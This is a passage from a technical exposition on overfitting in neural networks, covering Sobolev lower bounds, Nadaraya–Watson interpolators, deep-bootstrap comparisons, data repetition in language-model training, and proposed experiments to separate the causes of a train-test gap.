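Experiments suggest that the true requirement is milder. Kornowski and colleagues trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 500 or 2,000 points and saw overfitting change gradually from tempered to nearly benign as $d$ increased relative to $n$. Changing the width from 50 to 3,000 neurons made almost no difference. When $q$ was close to one half, the error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimensions they tried. The theory for high dimension also assumes a constant target, and they leave open what happens with other targets.

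### Smooth interpolators in fixed dimension

One might hope that choosing a very smooth interpolator prevents harm in any dimension. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, prove that it does not. They measure smoothness by the Sobolev norm of $W^{k,p}$, which adds up the sizes of all derivatives up to order $k$, where the size of a function $g$ is $(\int|g|^p)^{1/p}$. Suppose that

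$$\frac dp<k<\frac{3d}{2p}$$

and that an interpolator's norm is at most $\gamma$ times the smallest norm of any interpolator. If the labels are noisy, the best predictor is itself smooth and the input density lies between two positive constants, then for large enough $n$ the excess risk is, with high probability, at least

$$C\,\gamma^{-pd/(kp-d)},$$

where $C>0$ does not depend on $n$. For $p=2$, the range of $k$ is 16 to 22 derivatives in dimension 30 and 126 to 187 in dimension 250. The lower limit on $k$ guarantees that functions with a finite norm are continuous, so that fitting a value at a point is meaningful.

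The proof has three steps.

1. Put a smooth bump at each training point, as high as its label and narrow enough not to overlap with the others. Neighbouring points are typically about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, and the sum of the bumps has a norm whose $p$-th power is at most of order $n^{kp/d}$. The smoothest interpolator cannot have a larger norm than this.
2. Show that a fixed share of the training points have labels well away from the best prediction and no neighbour closer than a multiple of $n^{-1/d}$.
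3. Use a Sobolev inequality, by which a function can change quickly near a point only if it has a large norm there. The interpolator has to divide its limited norm among about $n$ separate neighbourhoods. Near most of the badly labelled points it therefore stays close to the wrong label throughout a ball whose radius is a fixed fraction of $n^{-1/d}$. Each ball has a volume of order $1/n$, so about $n$ of them cover a fixed share of the space.

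Smoothness makes the spikes about as wide as the spacing between points, so more data does not reduce the share of inputs they affect. This share can still be tiny in high dimension, because halving a ball's radius in 250 dimensions divides its volume by about $10^{75}$. The constant $C$ may therefore be far too small to matter, so the theorem is compatible with benign overfitting when $d$ grows with $n$.

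### Changing the width of the spikes

The Nadaraya–Watson interpolator makes the role of spike width explicit. It classifies a new input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{y_i}{|x-x_i|^\beta}.$$

The weight of a training point becomes infinite as $x$ approaches it, so the rule fits every label. *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir, 2025) shows that the exponent $\beta$ determines the type of overfitting. The distance to the $i$-th nearest training point grows like $i^{1/d}$, so its weight is roughly proportional to $i^{-\beta/d}$.

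- **For $\beta>d$, overfitting is tempered.** These weights have a finite sum, so a few neighbours decide the prediction. At $\beta=2d$ the nearest point has about 61% of the total weight, and if its label is wrong, the prediction is usually wrong too. The error is at most proportional to the share of flipped labels, up to logarithms.
- **For $\beta=d$, overfitting is benign**, as Devroye and colleagues proved in 1998. With 4,000 points, the nearest has only about 11% of the weight, and this share tends to zero as $n$ grows.
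- **For $\beta<d$, overfitting can be catastrophic.** At $\beta=d/2$ the nearest 100 of 4,000 points have only about 15% of the weight, so distant points can outvote them. If a small region with label $-1$ lies inside a much larger one with label $+1$, the rule can get the whole small region wrong, however rare the flipped labels are.

Barzilai and colleagues call overfitting catastrophic if the error stays above a positive constant however little noise there is. This is a weaker requirement than an error rate as high as that of random guessing. In one of their simulations, 10% of the inputs lay in the small region, and as $\beta$ fell below $d$, the error soon reached 10% at every noise level. For data on the surface of a sphere in three dimensions, the best exponent $\beta$ was 2, the surface's intrinsic dimension. If this dimension is uncertain, it is safer to choose $\beta$ too large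 than too small.

Park and colleagues use narrow spikes to make a trained two-layer ReLU network overfit benignly in any fixed dimension of at least 2. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere. Before training, a small share of the neurons get Gaussian weights, and each of the others is active only on a tiny cap around a random centre. Gradient flow then trains the inner weights and the constants. The Gaussian neurons learn the target much as ridge regression would, while the cap neurons fit the remaining error at each training point. Each cap covers a share of the sphere of order $n^{-2}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the spikes at all $n$ training points together affect only about $1/n$ of new inputs. Neurons confined to small caps also cause the harm in neural shattering, but here the caps shrink fast enough as $n$ grows to be harmless.

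In dimension 4 or higher, the proof of this guarantee uses a width of up to order $n^9$, which is about $10^{32}$ for 4,000 points, and a training time of order $n^3$. Park and colleagues simulated the corresponding kernel method in three dimensions, but did not test a finite network. In the simulation, the average excess risk fell from 14% of the noise variance with 250 points to 0.6% with 4,000. It is an open question whether networks with ordinary starting weights can develop such narrow neurons during training.

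### Why the run with 4,000 points is different

The gap in Wojtowytsch and E's experiment is still harmful. Their labels have no noise, so all of the population risk is excess risk. This risk is high because the network failed to learn the target.

Harmless spikes would not have changed this. Suppose a network learned only the linear part of the coordinate maxima in dimension 250, leaving a remainder with variance of about 0.78. Suppose it then fitted that remainder at the 4,000 training points with spikes too narrow to affect new inputs. Its training error would be zero and its population risk would be 0.78, all of it excess risk. If the target were linear and the labels had noise of variance 0.78, the network would have the same gap between training error and population risk but almost no excess risk.

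## Experiments that tell the causes apart

A single pair of training and test curves is usually consistent with several causes. We can separate them by changing one thing, retraining, and comparing the test errors. Each version needs to be trained on several training sets and from several random initializations, because a new draw of either can change the test error by itself.

### The same number of steps on fresh data

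Train a network twice from the same starting weights, with the same step sizes and the same number of steps. One run reuses the $n$ training points, and the other draws new points at every step. If $f_t$ is the network after $t$ steps on reused points and $g_t$ is the network after $t$ steps on fresh ones, then

$$R(f_t)=R(g_t)+\big[R(f_t)-R(g_t)\big].$$

$R(g_t)$ is the risk that this network reaches in $t$ steps with unlimited data. It includes error from slow learning, the limits of what the network can represent, and label noise. The bracketed term is the added risk from having only $n$ points.

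The fresh-data run has no gap between training and test error. Each new batch is independent of the current network, so its loss, measured before the step, is an unbiased estimate of the population risk. Montanari and Urbani note that the gap is also negligible during the first pass through any training set, before training revisits a point.

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) introduced this comparison for neural networks in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*. They call the bracketed term the *bootstrap error*, after the statistical bootstrap, which draws repeatedly from one sample instead of taking new samples from the population.

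"The Deep Bootstrap Framework" compared image classifiers trained on 50,000 images for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with the same classifiers trained once on 5 million images. The standard CIFAR-10 set is too small for this, so a diffusion model generated 6 million similar images and an accurate classifier labeled them. The paper measured the *soft error*, which is one minus the probability the network gives to the correct class. Both runs stopped when the training error on the reused images reached 1%. After that point, the run on reused images hardly changes while the run on fresh images keeps improving, so the difference would grow with more steps.

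The two test errors stayed close for a ResNet, a fully connected network and a vision transformer, even where the gap between training and test error was large. Among 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks, the two test errors were often within 3 percentage points of each other. The fully connected network did worse than the ResNet largely because it also learned more slowly from fresh images. A large gap between training and test error therefore does not prove that more data would have lowered the test error within the same number of steps.

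Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021), in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods*, prove that kernel methods can behave this way. They compare gradient flow on $n$ points with gradient flow on the population risk, for inputs on a sphere. If $n$ lies well between $d^s$ and $d^{s+1}$, the training error falls to zero around time $n$, but the test errors of the two runs stay together until about time $d^{s+1}$. After that, the population run can reach a lower test error. For 4,000 points in 250 dimensions, ignoring constants, these times are 4,000 and 62,500. Between them, the finite-sample run has a large gap between training and test error, but its test error is still no worse than the population run's, so comparing the runs at several times is useful.

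The difference in test error between the two runs can also be small because the fresh-data run does badly too. Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model in 1,000 dimensions, where ten coordinates have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.1. When the label equals the first coordinate and there are 20 training points, fresh data help a great deal. When the label is only the sign of that coordinate and there are 100 points, the two test errors stay close while the gap between training and test error grows. No linear function can get below a mean squared error of $1-2/\pi\approx0.36$ on the second task, which limits how much fresh data can help.

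The result also depends on the error measure. For a ResNet, the two soft errors stayed close while the test losses diverged sharply, because long training on reused images made the weights grow and pushed the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. Nakkiran and colleagues also found larger differences with small samples and without data augmentation, which randomly alters each image every time it is used.

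A fresh-data run of Wojtowytsch and E's experiment would draw 4,000 new points at every gradient step. This would add little computation, because in dimension 250 the new inputs take a million random numbers, while the inner layer alone takes 1.5 billion multiplications. Unlike full gradient descent on a fixed sample, fresh batches make the gradient random. A third run on one fixed sample of a million points would show whether that randomness matters, but each step would take 250 times as much computation.

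Researchers usually can't generate more real data, but they can train one model for many epochs on a small part of the set and another for a few epochs on the whole set, as a substitute for fresh data. Nakkiran and colleagues did this with photographs of dogs and birds, comparing 120 epochs on 10,000 images with fewer than 8 epochs on 155,000.

### Repeated and fresh text

Developers of language models face this question because they often have less good text than their computing budget could use. Each run in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) trained a model with about 54 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, on 3.2 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One run used 3.2 billion different tokens once, and the others repeated smaller sets up to 32 times. The table gives the loss on new text in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one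 byte of text with the model's predictions. Muon and AdamW are optimizers.

| Epochs | Different tokens | Loss with Muon | Loss with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 billion | 1.113 | 1.153 |
| 2 | 1.6 billion | 1.115 | 1.154 |
| 4 | 800 million | 1.124 | 1.158 |
| 8 | 400 million | 1.161 | 1.189 |
| 16 | 200 million | 1.280 | 1.283 |
| 32 | 100 million | 1.868 | 1.761 |

Using each token twice raised the loss by less than 0.002 bits per byte compared with fresh text, which Chai and Xiong treat as too small to distinguish from chance. In another two-epoch comparison, the increase ranged from 0.0003 to 0.003 when only the random seed changed. With 32 epochs, the loss was higher than with fresh text by 68% under Muon and 53% under AdamW.

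They then trained five model sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, with up to 16 epochs. The cost of repetition relative to fresh text closely followed

$$0.0203\,z^{1.07},\qquad z=(k-1)\,\frac pU,$$

where $k$ is the number of epochs, $p$ is the number of parameters including embeddings, and $U$ is the number of different tokens. At one parameter per different token, two epochs cost 0.02 bits per byte and sixteen cost about 0.37. Repetition can even make a model worse than stopping after one pass. Of 80 repeated runs for which they also had a single epoch on the same amount of text, 21 ended with a higher loss than that single epoch.

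Parameters per data point therefore have a measurable effect in these models, but the penalty also depends on weight decay. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted a similar penalty to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut its coefficient by about 70%. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their formula probably overstates the penalty for models trained with it.

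The order of the training text also affects the loss on new text. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of text several times in a row, instead of going through the whole set each time, this loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. In a model of about 500 million parameters trained for eight epochs, the gap between the loss on unseen and seen text also shrank from 0.10 to 0.005. Because the gap can shrink while the model gets worse, the fresh-data comparison should use test errors instead of gaps.

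*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares training a model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 epochs on sets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens with a control that used 200 billion fresh tokens. For a set of one billion tokens, repeated text was about three quarters as effective as fresh text after 5.2 epochs, and larger sets could be repeated more. Yan and colleagues also prove for linear regression that the excess risk levels off near $\sigma^2d/n$ once the number of epochs is large compared with $\log n$. The remaining error then depends on the number of samples per dimension, and more epochs don't reduce it.

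*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when language models learn from long chains of reasoning, training for several epochs on a few examples can work better than training for one epoch on many more, with the same number of steps. If that happens, a shortage of different examples isn't what limits the model at that point in training.

These comparisons also require a complete learning-rate schedule for each run. In one of Chai and Xiong's experiments, two ways of repeating text swapped rank in the last tenth of training, as the learning rate fell towards zero. A checkpoint from the middle of a run would have given the wrong ranking.

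### More data, more neurons, more coordinates

If fresh data lower the test error, the sample is part of the problem, and the next step is to find out which of its properties matters. Training on a half and a quarter of the existing points shows how test error changes with sample size. This requires no new data and takes less compute than the original run.

A larger sample also delays overfitting. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained one ResNet on sets of different sizes, more images mainly postponed when the training error reached 1%. Until then, each test curve stayed fairly close to the curve for training on fresh data. After a fixed number of steps, the larger sample may show no gap between training and test error only because the model has not started to overfit yet, so we should also compare the runs at equal training error. Near the peak of double descent, more data can also raise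 the test error.

Training networks of different widths on the same data tests the effect of the parameter count. The scaling must keep the learning speed comparable across widths, as mean-field scaling does. Two widths are too few to reveal a double descent curve, and the compute per training step grows in proportion to the width.

Whether a larger language model does better than a smaller one can depend on when training stops. Chai and Xiong trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens. After 32 epochs, the loss of the model labelled 59 million parameters was 0.09 bits per byte lower than after one epoch, while the loss of the model with 2 billion was 0.50 higher. The larger model overfitted sooner, but its best loss, reached after four epochs, was 0.964, compared with 1.040 for the smaller model.

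Adding coordinates changes the Wasserstein distance and the parameter count together, but we can choose whether the target uses the new coordinates. Suppose $g$ is the difference of coordinate maxima in dimension 30. We can extend the inputs to 240 dimensions and train on 4,000 points with either of two targets:

$$f_1(x)=g(x_1,\dots,x_{30}),\qquad f_2(x)=\frac1{\sqrt8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}g(x_{30j-29},\dots,x_{30j}).$$

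The target $f_1$ ignores 210 coordinates, and $f_2$ uses all of them. Both have the same variance and a Lipschitz constant of 6.2, and the inputs and network are the same for both. If the gap between training and test error comes from the position of the sample or the number of parameters alone, it should be about equal for the two targets. If it comes from how much the network has to learn, it should be larger for $f_2$. The targets aren't perfectly matched, because the largest value of $f_2$ is 2.8 times that of $f_1$, which loosens the Wasserstein bound for squared loss.

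Appending columns of random numbers to real data is easy, but the result needs careful interpretation. The irrelevant coordinates make the useful directions harder to find, but when the labels are noisy, they can also make overfitting less harmful.

### Easier targets and shuffled labels

Replacing the labels with an easier target, while keeping the same inputs and network, tests whether the sample's position and the parameter count are enough to produce the gap between training and test error. With real inputs, one can fit a linear model to the data and use its predictions as the new labels, scaled to the variance of the original labels.

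A very easy target can make the answer trivial. Training error cannot be negative, so the gap is at most the population risk, which is small when a network has learned the target almost perfectly. A series of increasingly difficult targets is more informative. For the coordinate maxima, we could start with the linear part and add the nonlinear remainder in steps, keeping the total variance at 1.

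If the labels are shuffled among the training points, the network can fit them only by memorizing the sample. This test takes one more training run of the same length. If the training error stays near the variance of the labels, the network probably did not memorize much of the true data in that time either. If the training error falls, the network could have memorized the true data, but the random-label experiments with image classifiers showed that this does not mean it did.

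Nakkiran and colleagues point out that with purely random labels, a classifier does no better than chance whether the data are fresh or reused. The bootstrap error is then about zero although the gap is large. Squared loss behaves differently. If the labels have mean 0 and variance 1 and do not depend on the input, every predictor $f$ has population risk

$$R(f)=1+\mathbb E f(x)^2 .$$

With shuffled labels, the lowest possible risk on fresh data is 1, achieved by predicting zero everywhere. A network that has memorized the shuffled labels exceeds this risk by the mean square of its predictions on new inputs. If that excess is near zero, the network fits the training points with narrow spikes that barely change its predictions elsewhere. A large excess means that fitting the sample disturbs predictions throughout the input space, as the rising population risk suggests for the 4,000-point run.

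Shuffling only 5% or 10% of the training labels tests how sensitive the network is to label noise. The test labels stay unshuffled because noise in them would raise the test error even for a perfect predictor.

### What each cause predicts

The table shows the results to expect when each cause acts alone. "Sample position" means the explanation based on the Wasserstein distance, with the Lipschitz constant of the loss unchanged.

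| Run | Sample position | Too many parameters | Too few points for the target | Slow learning | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh data, same steps | Lower test error | Lower test error | Lower test error | Same test error | Lower test error |
| More data, same width | Gap hardly changes in high dimension | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks | Both errors stay high | Gap shrinks |
| More neurons, same data | No change | Gap grows | Little change | Little change | Test error may peak near exact fit |
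| New coordinates irrelevant instead of used | Same gap | Same gap | Smaller gap | Faster learning | Similar gap |
| Easier target | Same gap | Same gap | Smaller gap | Both errors fall faster | Gap remains |
| Shuffled labels, same steps | No clear prediction | Training error falls fast | Training error falls about as fast as with true labels | Training error stays high | Training error falls |

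The fresh-data run separates slow learning from the other causes but does not distinguish the other causes from one another. Several causes can also act together. For example, a network may memorize the sample while it slowly learns the target, in which case fresh data remove the gap between training and test error but leave the test error high.

### The verdict on the two proposed reasons

Wojtowytsch and E report no fresh-data run, but their run with 20,000 points is a partial substitute. For the coordinate maxima in dimension 250, population risk rose with 4,000 points but fell with 20,000, so the small sample is the likely cause of the rise. The four cases below show how well different measures of whether a sample is "too small" match this result.

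| $d$ | $n$ | $W_1$ at least | Parameters per data point | Samples per dimension | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20,000 | 1.77 | 2.4 | 667 | Not appreciable |
| 30 | 4,000 | 1.87 | 12 | 133 | Not appreciable |
| 250 | 20,000 | 7.26 | 19 | 80 | Not appreciable |
| 250 | 4,000 | 7.31 | 95 | 16 | Large for the coordinate maxima |

The Wasserstein distance rises with dimension, as Wojtowytsch and E say. But in dimension 250 its lower bound is almost the same for both sample sizes, and only the smaller sample produced a gap between training and test error. If the loss had a much larger Lipschitz constant with 4,000 points, the difference between the two runs would come almost entirely from how the network fitted the points rather than from the distance.

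The run with the gap had by far the most parameters per data point and the fewest samples per dimension. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations because every run had 1,500 neurons, so the number of parameters per data point, $m(d+2)/n$, is almost exactly 1,500 divided by the number of samples per dimension, $n/d$. The results are therefore consistent with the parameter explanation but do not test it.

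Two new runs in dimension 250, with the coordinate maxima as the target, would separate the two ratios:

| Neurons | $n$ | Parameters per data point | Samples per dimension | Gap if parameters decide | Gap if samples per dimension decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (done) | 4,000 | 95 | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| 300 (new) | 4,000 | 19 | 16 | No | Yes |
| 7,500 (new) | 20,000 | 95 | 80 | Yes | No |
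| 1,500 (done) | 20,000 | 19 | 80 | No | No |

The run with 300 neurons needs a fifth as much compute per step as the original run with 4,000 points, so it makes sense to do it first. But if its training error also stays high, there may be no gap between training and test error simply because the narrower network learns more slowly. The run with 7,500 neurons avoids this ambiguity but needs 25 times as much compute as the original.

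A run in dimension 30 with 480 points would test the Wasserstein explanation. It would have 16 samples per dimension and 100 parameters per data point, close to the values in the run that failed, but its lower bound on $W_1$ is only about 2.0. A gap between training and test error would show that a small sample can cause the same failure without a large distance. If no gap appeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the coordinate maxima are closer to linear in dimension 30 and therefore easier to learn.

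The missing evidence that is easiest to get may be the training and test risks for the Barron target with 4,000 points in dimension 250, which Wojtowytsch and E already had. If that run showed no gap between the two risks, then neither the sample's position nor the parameter count was enough to cause one, since both were the same for the two targets.

The brief description of the 4,000-point run also limits what we can conclude. Without the final risks, we can't tell whether the network ended slightly or many times worse than it started. We would also need repetitions to know how much the result depended on one draw of 4,000 points.
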